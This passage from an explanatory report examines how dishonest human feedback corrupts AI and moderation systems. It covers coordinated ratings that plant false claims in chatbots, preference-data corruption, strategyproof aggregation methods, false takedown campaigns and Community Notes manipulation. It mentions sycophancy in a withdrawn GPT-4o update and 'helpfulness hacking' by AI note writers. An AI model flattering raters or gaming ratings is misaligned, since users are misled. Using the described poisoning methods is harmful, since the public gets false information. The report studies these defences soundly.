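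A chatbot developer has even less information for spotting dishonest ratings than a leaderboard operator does. Thumbs ratings cover countless private conversations instead of contributing to one public ranking, and a rating on an unusual subject may have nothing to compare it with. Han and colleagues found that their reward for hearts sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. They used software to remove examples that encouraged unsafe behaviour from the data behind that reward, but this reduced the problem only slightly. They kept most of the data, including adversarial examples, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

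That approach can work against answers that are recognisably dangerous. It is less likely to stop a false stock market report, because a model trained to detect unsafe content would classify it as harmless. Insecure code may also get through if the safety reward doesn't cover it.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it collected and used feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users' ratings looked good. Both changes address the failure of April 2025, in which people sincerely liked answers that weren't good for them. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, though. Han and colleagues found that signals such as whether someone keeps using the chatbot can be much harder to predict from individual answers. Measuring long-term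 satisfaction also doesn't identify liars, because a person trying to plant a false claim may come back every day.

Limiting how much one account can contribute would address deliberate manipulation more directly. If a developer used no more than five ratings from each account on any one subject, the 200 malicious examples in Hillel and colleagues' standard experiment would require at least 40 accounts. The limit would not affect most honest users, because few of them rate the same subject that often. But a determined person could open or buy the accounts, as some paid annotators already do, and the developer would then have to detect that they belong to the same person.

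## Can preference training be designed so that lying does not pay?

Preference training can be designed to remove the incentive to lie in simple cases. When raters disagree about a single quality, such as how long answers should be, a developer can combine their reports so that nobody gains by exaggerating. When raters choose among many different answers, any method that removes all incentive to lie will sometimes produce a much worse model than another method could have produced with honest raters. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that leave raters little to gain from lying, or that work against one particular kind of liar.

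### Three raters and the length of an answer

Suppose three raters want a chatbot's answers to be 2, 4 and 9 sentences long, and each wants the final length to be as close as possible to their own figure. If the developer trains the chatbot towards the average, it will write 5 sentences. The third rater can get 9 by asking for 21, because (2 + 4 + 21) / 3 = 9. Even if the first rater responds by asking for 0, the average only falls to 8.3.

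The median, or middle value, is 4, and it stays at 4 whether the third rater asks for 9, 21 or 1,000 sentences. The third rater, who wants longer answers, could change the median only by asking for fewer than 4 sentences, which would make the answers shorter. The first rater, who wants shorter answers, could change it only by asking for more than 4, which would make them longer. The second rater already gets the length they want. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

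*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a general test for whether a rule removes the incentive to lie. Other people's reports must fix a menu of possible outcomes for each rater, and an honest report must select the rater's favourite item on it. Suppose two raters report preferred lengths of 2 and 4, and a third prefers 9. The median rule gives the third rater a menu of lengths from 2 to 4, and an honest report selects 4, the closest to 9. The average rule fails the test because an honest report produces 5, although the rater could get 9 by exaggerating.

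The median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If the first two raters hardly care about length and the third needs detailed answers for work, the chatbot still writes 4 sentences. The third rater can also cheat by opening two more accounts, which changes the reports to 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9 and raises the median to 9.

### Why three possible answers are harder than a length

The ways people can disagree about length are limited, because someone whose ideal is 2 sentences will prefer 4 to 9, but people can rank several different answers in any order. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings. If at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, or the same voter's favourite always wins.

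Ordinary reward modelling works like one of these voting rules, the Borda count, in which each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that training implicitly uses this rule when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record.

Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C in every possible pair. Three of them like A best, then B, then C. The other two like B best, then A, then C. A wins 8 of the 15 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none, so A gets the highest reward. If the two who like B best lie only when comparing A with C, and claim that C is better, A wins 6 comparisons, B still wins 7 and C wins 2. B now gets the highest reward, although three of the five raters prefer A to B.

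### How much damage can one rater do?

Some newer training methods estimate each rater's rewards separately before combining them, so that minority views don't disappear into the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate these methods too.

One of their examples, put in everyday terms, has a rater who cares only about brevity and another who cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities. Answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. A is worth 0.5 to each rater, for a total of 1, which beats B's 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth 0 to them. The apparent totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the chatbot learns to give B and the first rater gains 0.25. A method designed to please the least satisfied rater has a similar weakness, because raters can exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

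Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result arbitrarily bad for the group. Suppose nine raters each get 1 point from answer A and nothing from B, while a tenth gets 0.01 points from B and nothing from A. If the method allows rewards of up to 10, the tenth can claim 10 points for B. The method then chooses B over A, which has a total of 9, and the group gets 0.01 points instead of 9.

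The tenth rater can do this without typing in a number. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a true difference of 0.01 points picks B barely more than half the time, while someone with a difference of 10 points picks it almost every time. A rater who picks B in every comparison therefore appears to have a very strong preference.

This extreme result depends on estimating each rater's rewards separately and then adding them up. If the developer instead pools all the comparisons, as in basic RLHF, the tenth rater supplies only a tenth of them. The other nine choose A 73% of the time, so A wins about 66% of the pooled comparisons even if the tenth always chooses B. Pooling limits what one person can gain by exaggerating, but lies can still decide a close contest, as in the example with five raters.

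### From a training method to an election

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no reason to lie, can always find the best policy (a trained model's way of choosing its answers). With *k* raters, the policy from any such method is in the worst case *k* times worse than the best one, measured by the raters' average reward.

The proof uses the training method to decide an election. The candidates are possible answers to a single question, and the voters are raters. A rater's favourite answer is worth 1 point, the second choice slightly less, say 0.99, and all the others almost nothing. The developer trains a model on the raters' reports, and the answer the model gives wins. If raters can't gain by lying in their reports, voters can't gain by lying in this election, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem then implies that either one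 rater always gets their favourite or at most two answers can ever win.

Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, which is worth 9.9 points in total. If one rater dictates the result, the model gives that rater's favourite, which is worth about 1 point in total. If only two answers can ever win, in some cases all ten raters will want something else and get almost nothing.

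Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. Picking one of the ten raters at random still gives an answer worth about 1 point. With 1,000 raters, the compromise would be worth nearly 1,000 times as much as the answer the model gave.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that avoids this result by assuming more about the raters and the model. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes the observed choices most probable. The method treats each rater's reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as an answer's length and warmth.

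The developer first estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons. A limited number of comparisons can't determine the weights exactly, so the developer also works out which other weights are plausible. For every combination of plausible weights, the developer takes the median weight for each feature across the raters. The developer then scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians and chooses the policy with the highest score.

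For example, three raters might have estimated weights of −1, 0.5 and 3 on warmth. If each estimate could be off by 0.2, the true median is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the developer makes the chatbot as warm as possible. If each could be off by 0.6, the true median is between −0.1 and 1.1. A warm or a cold chatbot might then be unwelcome, so the cautious choice is a neutral one.

If the developer knew every rater's weights exactly, honesty would always be a best strategy. The best policy turns each feature up or down as far as it will go, so only the sign of that feature's median weight would matter. The rater with a weight of 3 already has a positive weight, so claiming 300 wouldn't change the median's sign. Claiming a negative weight could only make the chatbot colder, which this rater doesn't want.

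With real comparisons, errors in the estimates leave a little room to gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain is at most roughly proportional to

*κ* × √(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, and *κ* is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Making four times as many comparisons halves this limit.

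The policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most roughly √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), leaving out a similar factor for coverage. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, or eight times as many in total. The method may do better than this limit in practice.

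It also relies on several assumptions that don't fit chatbots well. It assumes that the reward adds up a short list of known features, but modern reward models are neural networks, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complicated rewards to future work. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the full range of possible policies, because a liar might push the model towards any of them. Most guarantees in this field require good coverage of only the best policy.

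The strongest assumption is that the model can set every feature independently. This is why the election argument, in which giving one answer means not giving the others, doesn't apply to the method. But a chatbot can't write an answer that is both under 50 words and full of detailed examples. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the related point that, in general, even if a reward model combines people's judgments in a desirable way, the policy trained on it may not have the same good properties.

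Finally, the median weight has to be close to the average. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike warmth, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love it, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so a warm chatbot would be best for the group. But the median is −0.1, so the method produces a cold one. Recruiting more raters with the same mix of opinions wouldn't help.

### Counting votes instead of strength of feeling

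Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a simpler way to stop exaggeration, which is to record only which of two answers each rater prefers and hold a separate vote on every question. A false vote can then only help the answer the rater likes less. But six people with a slight preference can outvote four who would suffer serious harm.

They also consider following one rater chosen at random. A single model can have the same average effect by giving each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. If seven out of ten raters prefer A, the model gives A 70% of the time, and a rater who lies only moves the model further from their own preference. Basic pooled RLHF comes close to this rule if raters always pick the answer they prefer and each supplies the same share of the labels on every question.

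Ordinary users don't meet the second condition, because they decide which subjects to ask about and rate. The analysis also assumes that the model always chooses between two prepared answers, while a real chatbot can give countless answers to any question. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their rules to real people's preferences about chatbot answers, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. This let them compare who would gain or lose under each rule, but not see whether people would lie.

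### Charging for influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one model, such as hospitals in the same city or departments of a company. Each group reports its size and how much it values different outputs. The paper proves that without payments, groups can usually gain by misreporting. A group that places some value on every output but likes some more than others can gain by understating the value of its least favourite output, whatever the other groups report.

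Their remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss its report causes the others. Suppose version B of a hospital's model is worth $50,000 more than version A to the surgeons, while A is worth $30,000 more to the radiologists and $10,000 more to the pharmacists. The hospital chooses B, and the surgeons pay the $40,000 that the others lose.

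If the radiologists falsely claim that A is worth $60,000 to them, the hospital chooses A. The radiologists then owe $40,000, which is the surgeons' loss of $50,000 minus the pharmacists' gain of $10,000. Since A is worth only $30,000 to the radiologists, the lie costs them $10,000. But the payments work only against liars who act alone. If the radiologists and the pharmacists each claim $60,000, A would still win if either group were left out, so neither group pays anything.

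These liars must also put a monetary value on the model and be willing to pay a bill. That may be true of corporate customers, but not of annotators, whom the company pays. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that companies can't use contracts or test questions with anonymous users. It proposes filtering and weighting their ratings using known differences in quality between the models they compare. Someone who rates dishonestly on only one subject could probably get through such a filter.

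In experiments with real language models, Sun and colleagues found that some lies were profitable and that their payments encouraged honest reports. A trial in which organisations spend their own money would be a harder test.

### Giving more weight to raters with a good record

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes rewarding honesty with influence instead of money. In each round, raters state the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer later learns from customers which answer was better, and reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of their predictions.

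A rater who believes that A has an 80% chance of being better does best by saying so. Their expected squared error is then 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, compared with 0.2 if they claim to be 100% certain. With five raters and 100 rounds of this situation, Hao and Duan's formula would give a rater who was always honest about 1.6 times the final weight of one who always exaggerated.

This works if the liar wants as much influence as possible over the whole period. It doesn't stop someone who builds up a good record and then uses it for one important lie. It also requires a reliable outcome to compare the predictions with. Customer feedback can serve as that outcome for some tasks, but users also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a rater who had objected to it would have lost influence.

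Hao and Duan prove that the median rule fails in their setting, although it works with the three raters. The results differ because the raters have different goals. A rater who cares about the length of the chatbot's answers has no reason to lie under the median rule. In Hao and Duan's model, each rater wants the developer to choose their report, so they all try to guess the middle report and end up giving the same number, which may be nobody's real opinion. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that people are more likely to care about the finished model. That seems right for someone with a political or commercial aim, but a professional annotator may care more about their standing.

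Hao and Duan ran their simulation with Reddit posts and a model trained to summarise them, but they generated the raters' opinions and the "true" outcomes at random. The simulation confirms that their formula finds the most accurate raters, but it does not show whether real people would respond to the formula honestly.

### Tolerating a fixed share of false reports

A developer can also try to limit the damage from lying instead of changing raters' incentives. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker can see all the data and change up to a fixed fraction of it in any way. This assumption doesn't depend on the attacker's motives, so it covers people whom no payment would deter.

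Their method fits a reward model, sets aside the comparisons that fit it worst, and refits it to the rest, repeating this until the results stop improving much. It then chooses a policy cautiously to allow for the remaining uncertainty. If the data cover all the possibilities well, the remaining error is nearly proportional to the fraction of comparisons that are corrupted. With weaker coverage, their best upper limit on the error falls with the square root of that fraction, so halving the limit requires removing three-quarters of the corruption.

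The developer has to choose how much of the data the method discards. In the earlier example of 100 raters choosing between A and B, ten lies cut A's votes from 73 to 63 and the reward gap from about 1 to 0.53. Discarding the ten comparisons that fit worst removes ten votes for B and raises the gap to 0.85. But if nobody lied, the same step removes ten honest votes for B, which undercounts the minority who prefer it and raises the gap from about 1 to 1.46.

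The method also offers little protection on subjects that few people rate. If 200 people praise a false claim about an animal nobody else has asked about, their ratings are consistent and fit the reward model perfectly, so the method is more likely to set aside the one honest complaint than the false praise.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) proposes a gentler version that adds a separate correction to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison and assumes most corrections are zero. It also extends the idea to direct preference optimisation. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, tested a related method on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. They found many apparent mislabels without a verified sample, and removing these improved the results of several training methods. This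 is good evidence that filtering helps with real preference data, though most of the errors were probably honest mistakes.

Developers may not notice that there are bad labels to filter out. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers trained two small reward models on copies of HH-RLHF with between 0 and 50% of the labels randomly swapped. With 30% swapped, the smaller model still identified the preferred answer more than 61% of the time, although swapping 16% was enough to halve the average gap between its rewards for preferred and rejected answers. Halving the gap in the larger model took 33%. Deliberate lies about one subject could be even harder to notice, because they might barely affect overall accuracy.

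### Do worst cases matter with thousands of raters?

To get exactly 9 sentences, the third rater had to know that the other two had asked for a total of 6. If they had asked for 8 and 10, a report of 21 would have produced answers of 13 sentences, while an honest report of 9 would have produced 9. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their reports. Most annotators don't know how their reports are combined and can't see one another's ratings.

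A single rater also has less influence in a larger group. Among 1,000 raters, one who wants 9 sentences but asks for 21 raises the average by only 0.012 sentences, and hardly anyone would plan a lie for so small a change. But if 100 raters do this together, the average rises by 1.2 sentences. The median doesn't change if those 100 already wanted answers longer than the median, so median-like rules can be useful even when no individual has much reason to lie.

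The pattern behind the *k*-fold loss is also unlikely in a large group, since it requires every rater to have a different favourite and nearly everyone to agree on a close second choice. A Borda count would select that compromise if most people were honest, because it also gives credit for second choices. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but a developer with a large and varied panel could reasonably choose a method that is manipulable in theory, then measure how much coordinated lying it takes to change the results.

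Not knowing the other reports is less of an obstacle to lying when it is obvious which lie would help. The groups in Sun and colleagues' model can gain by lying without knowing anything about the other reports, and a user who wants to spread a false claim only has to know that a thumbs-up makes the AI more likely to repeat it.

A chatbot with millions of ratings may also have very few on a particular subject. It might have only five about a small town's mayor, perhaps all from people with a stake in the next election, and three accounts would be enough to control the median. Manipulation would be harder if the developer required support from people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does on the social network X, but five ratings are too few for that method. The developer could instead ignore users' ratings on such a subject until it has collected ratings from people it chose.

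## What happens when users' complaints train content moderation?

False complaints can cause people to lose posts and accounts, and can distort the software that moderates later posts. The risk is greatest when a platform trains the software directly on users' clicks. A human reviewer's decision is a better label, though complainants still influence which posts the reviewer sees. Community Notes, X's system of public corrections, relies on agreement between people who usually disagree. That makes it harder to rig with sheer numbers, but also keeps many accurate corrections from appearing.

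### From a complaint to a label

Users complain about a post by clicking a "report" button, often called a flag, and many platforms then ask them to choose a category. The category affects how soon anyone looks at the post. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, explain that YouTube reviewed complaints about sexual content involving minors immediately, while complaints about drug abuse might wait. Software ranks the complaints by how serious they seem. A reviewer then keeps the post, removes it or passes a difficult case to the company's policy team. Platforms such as Meta use the reviewer's verdict as a label to train classifiers.

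Even if every reviewer is honest, people who file complaints can influence whose posts are removed by mistake. Suppose a group of activists publishes 1,000 posts that all follow the rules, and reviewers wrongly remove 5% of the harmless posts they see. Reviewers would normally see 20 of the group's posts and remove about one, but if the group's opponents report all 1,000, reviewers will remove about 50.

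The effect on the classifier depends on how the platform treats posts that nobody reviewed. If it counts them as harmless, the activists' apparent rate of rule-breaking rises from 0.1% to 5%. If it trains only on reviewed posts, the rate is 5% with or without the campaign, and the campaign adds 950 correct examples of harmless posts. Training only on reviewed posts creates the selective labels problem, but here it would protect the activists' later posts. It wouldn't restore the 50 posts that reviewers removed.

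### What a flag leaves out

Crawford and Gillespie call flags a "thin" form of communication. Users of the video service Vine could only report a video or not. Other sites offered menus of reasons, but none let users say that a post was disturbing but still worth keeping. YouTube had to make that judgement itself in 2009, when it kept a heavily flagged video of a dying Iranian protester because the video was newsworthy.

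Other users' silence is even harder to interpret. If 200 of a video's 100,000 viewers flag it, the other 99,800 may have liked it, not cared, or not known about the button. Some may have found it offensive but thought it should stay up. A developer who labels unflagged videos "acceptable" treats all these kinds of silence as approval.

People also flag posts as a prank, to hurt a competitor or to take revenge for something that happened elsewhere. Crawford and Gillespie argue that this ambiguity can suit the platforms, which can cite complaints when they remove a post and dismiss them as manipulation when they keep one. In 2011 Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing in a British soap opera after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. It later restored the picture and apologised. Those users may have sincerely found the kiss offensive, but the category they chose did not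 describe the picture.

The makers of the game *League of Legends* let experienced players judge complaints about other players' behaviour. Players earned points for voting with the majority, and those who often voted against it could lose their right to vote. Like paid annotators, the players therefore had a reason to guess how others would judge.

### Organised complaints

Some campaigns are run openly. From 2007 until at least 2011, a group of bloggers ran "Operation Smackdown", which aimed to get pro-Muslim videos off YouTube. They published instructions for flagging videos as promoting terrorism, made playlists of targets and announced new ones on Twitter. Many participants may have believed the accusation, in which case they weren't misreporting strategically. But their complaints were not independent, so a thousand of them gave YouTube little more information than the first few.

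Abusers can also use the tools meant to protect people from them. In 2013, Twitter made it easier to report individual tweets after the campaigner Caroline Criado-Perez received many rape threats. A few weeks later, white supremacists were using the new report button to try to shut down feminists' accounts.

In 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against the same targets, mostly from real accounts and their duplicates. Some operators also created fake accounts in their targets' names, then reported the real accounts as fake. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* reports that the Vietnamese government described the accounts that Meta had removed as "anti-state".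 Gleicher does not attribute the campaign to the government.

Meta (2022) reported a similar network in Russia, which repeatedly accused people in Ukraine and Russia of invented violations to silence them. These cases are good evidence that organised groups file false complaints on a large scale. In its announcements, Meta doesn't say how many posts or accounts it wrongly removed as a result, or whether any of the decisions affected its classifiers.

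### Teaching Gmail to accept spam

Gmail users help train its spam filter when they mark a message as "not spam", and spammers have tried to exploit this. Bursztein, who headed Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how much spam got through because of them.

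As with chatbot ratings, Bursztein recommends limiting how much each account can contribute as one defence. Suppose 2,000 people each report one message from a spam campaign as spam, while the spammers use 50 accounts to submit 200 "not spam" reports each. Only 17% of the 12,000 reports are "spam" reports. If the developer counts at most five reports per account, the spammers' total falls from 10,000 to 250, and "spam" reports make up 89% of those counted.

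Google can also run a new version of the filter alongside the old one and compare their decisions before launching it. A sudden change could reveal an attack, though spammers who shifted the filter gradually would be harder to notice. Bursztein also suggests keeping a fixed collection of known spam and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly. Like the golden questions for annotators, this only protects against errors on the kinds of message in the collection.

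Attackers can also misuse positive feedback. Bursztein describes attackers who bought fake likes for other people's content, either to hide their own activity among innocent accounts or to make the platform punish the owners for cheating. He therefore advises developers never to link feedback directly to a penalty, and to combine it with other evidence first.

### Copyright notices by the million

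The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, lets online companies avoid liability for their users' copyright violations if they promptly remove material when a copyright holder complains. A company risks a lawsuit if it ignores a valid notice but usually loses little by acting on an invalid one. The person whose material is removed can object, but companies told Urban, Karaganis and Schofield that this procedure was impractical and rarely used (*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, 2016).

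Urban and colleagues examined a random sample from 108 million requests, mostly to remove pages from Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the page did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million such errors in the full set. About one in 14 raised a question of fair use, the right to use some copyrighted material without permission, so the questionable requests include some that a court might uphold.

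All the requests in this sample appeared to come from automated systems, so most of the errors probably had more to do with poor matching than malice. Some senders' software was still reporting websites that had closed. But a classifier trained on the results would learn from these errors whatever their cause. Google granted about 97.5% of requests at the time. Even if every request it refused was questionable, more than a quarter of those it granted were too.

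Google helped pay for the research, although Urban and colleagues say the company had no influence over the methods or results. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that most of the notices in the study went to Google, so the 30% doesn't apply to copyright complaints in general. That objection is fair, but it doesn't make the figure wrong for Google's web search.

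Requests to Google's image search came mostly from individuals and small businesses. Urban and colleagues had serious doubts about 70% of those requests, but one person had sent 53% of the sample, and those were probably all invalid. Without that person's requests, the questionable share would have been about 36%. A single persistent complainant can make a whole category of reports look much worse than it is.

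### The European Union's rules

Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full across the European Union since February 2024, a complainant's record can affect how platforms handle their notices. Anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. They have to explain why, give the content's exact location and usually provide their name and email address. The platform must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. The platform still decides each case itself. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must inform the regulator, which can withdraw the organisation's status.

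YouTube had already tried something similar. In 2014 it announced a group of "super flaggers" who could report up to 20 videos at a time. One was a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police, which used its status to report what it saw as extremist content. Giving priority to experts can improve the average quality of complaints, but it also gives them more influence over what reviewers see, and therefore over the labels.

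The Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" ones, meaning those a layperson could recognise as baseless without detailed analysis. Platforms must consider both the number of such notices and their share of all notices the person has sent. Unlike the older penalties for false accusers, this one poses little risk to an honest person who makes a single mistake.

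It would work well against someone like the prolific sender in the image search sample. It would help less with doubtful claims that require a legal judgement, such as those about fair use. It is also poorly suited to a campaign in which 1,000 people each send one false notice, because none of them sends notices frequently. The duty also covers notices about illegal content, while the Russian network had accused its targets of breaking Facebook's own policies.

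Platforms must publish how many people they suspend under this rule, and trusted flaggers must report each year on the notices they send. Those totals can show how often platforms use their powers, but a low number of suspensions could mean that few people abuse the system or that platforms rarely catch them.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes doesn't remove posts. Volunteers on X write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The algorithm counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same basic method, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out as a formula:

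predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is positive when the two viewpoints match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's general helpfulness. The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It works out viewpoints from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. A note normally needs an i_n above 0.40, and its f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

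In this example, each note has 100 ratings. Raters on one side have a viewpoint of −0.5 and those on the other +0.5. All raters are equally generous (i_u is 0), and μ is 0.2. The example leaves out the penalty for large values.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the −0.5 side | 80 of 80 | 40 of 50 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the +0.5 side | 0 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
| Overall share of "helpful" ratings | 80% | 80% |
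| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | −1 | 0 |
| General helpfulness (i_n) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

For note A, the formula predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the first side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the other. Shared viewpoint explains much of the support, so another 1,000 supporters from the first side would not help the note. For note B, viewpoint explains none of the support, so the whole difference between 0.8 and the average of 0.2 counts as helpfulness.

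The drawback is that most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 88% had the status "needs more ratings", and only 8% were rated helpful. Accurate notes on divisive subjects face a particular difficulty, because they can fail without any cheating if one side sincerely rejects them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the count in a Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none of the notes passed.

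### What coordinated raters can do

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note honestly, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With ratings as sparse and uneven as those on X, it left more than 40% unpublished in every version they tried, even though the raters were still honest.

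They then added raters who behaved normally except that they marked down notes that deserved publication. X's code discards people whose ratings often conflict with the final verdicts, and this worked while bad raters were rare. But when about 12% of raters consistently behaved this way, the only notes published were unhelpful ones. Even without coordinating, the bad raters had become numerous enough to change the verdicts used to judge them, much as the two lazy annotators made Ana look like the inaccurate one. When bad raters targeted only notes with a particular viewpoint, they could suppress those notes by making up between 5% and 20% of all raters. These percentages depend on how the simulated raters behave, so they are not a forecast for X.

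Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford and X, studied the opposite problem. They used real ratings to test whether a group could get a weak note published, assuming the group controlled accounts that appeared to hold different views. Among recent notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could pass the publication threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings, but none of the notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful could pass this way. They estimated that publishing one note would cost about $30, mainly to maintain the accounts.

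They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. This can happen when a note's supporters are all on one side and someone further out on that side rejects it, which makes the support look less partisan.

These results apply to the basic formula, without X's other protections. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, though a group whose accounts appear to hold opposing views can supply those ratings itself. In response to the study, X added a check based on ratings that it had requested from contributors. If a note's score from those ratings alone differs too much from its overall score, X doesn't publish it. A group can't choose which of its accounts X will ask to rate a note. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asked a random 1% of raters, the group would need about 100 times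 as many accounts.

### AI writers that learn from the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should write notes while only people rate them. The models would also learn from the ratings. A reward model would predict how people with various viewpoints would rate a draft, and software would use those predictions to calculate the draft's general helpfulness, i_n, which would serve as the reward. In the example above, note B would receive twice the reward of note A, whereas a reward based on average approval would be the same for both.

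X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the think tank R Street, found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes in the first seven months. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of the publicly visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. Most of that output came from X itself. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of the notes rated helpful in September.

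X's engineers describe the software behind those accounts in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). One of its language models is a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data, so the main idea in Li and colleagues' proposal is already in use. The software writes up to three drafts with each model and keeps the one scored highest by a classifier trained on past ratings. After submitting a note, it tracks the ratings and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed.

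Those deletions make success rates hard to compare. R Street found that 18% of AI notes were rated helpful, more than double the rate for human notes. DiResta counts deleted notes as failures and puts the rate for X's own accounts at about 9%, which is lower than the rates of some of the most prolific human writers. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker made a fairer comparison by running an independent AI writer and comparing its notes with human notes on the same posts. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, the AI notes were better on average after Li and Bakker adjusted for how many people saw each note.

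"Better" here means that raters preferred them. Li and colleagues warned from the start of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. An earlier study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate, so notes rated helpful have also tended to be accurate, at least on that subject. But those notes were written by people, who were not trained to score well on a prediction of what raters would like.

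Training the AI on the ratings could also let dishonest raters influence what it writes about other posts, including in notes they never see. False ratings of a chatbot's answers can have a similar effect. Selvam and colleagues measured only whether a group could change the status of a particular note.

Raters still decide which notes appear, but X's rules also influence which subjects AI writers choose. X limits how many notes an AI account may submit each day based on its success rate, which subtracts notes rated unhelpful from those rated helpful. An account with a 10% rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate may submit 500. If an account succeeded 20% of the time with fake photographs and scams, then switched to election rumours and succeeded 10% of the time, its daily limit would fall from 500 notes to 50, even if every note it wrote was accurate.

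## What happens when accusations feed police, welfare and immigration systems?

A false report to a public agency can do more harm than a false complaint on a social network, because it can send officials to someone's home rather than just remove a post or an account. Software now helps agencies decide where to patrol, which families to investigate and which tips to read first, and unequal reporting can distort all of these decisions. The evidence is strongest for policing, though most of it comes from simulations. There is much less evidence on child welfare and immigration.

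### Labels, inputs and text

The damage a false report can do depends on how the software uses it.

| How the software uses reports | Example | What a false report can change |
|---|---|---|
| As labels to learn from | Forecasts of where crime will happen | The forecast for a whole area, including people nobody reported |
| As inputs to a trained model | Allegheny County's child-welfare score | The score of the family named in the call |
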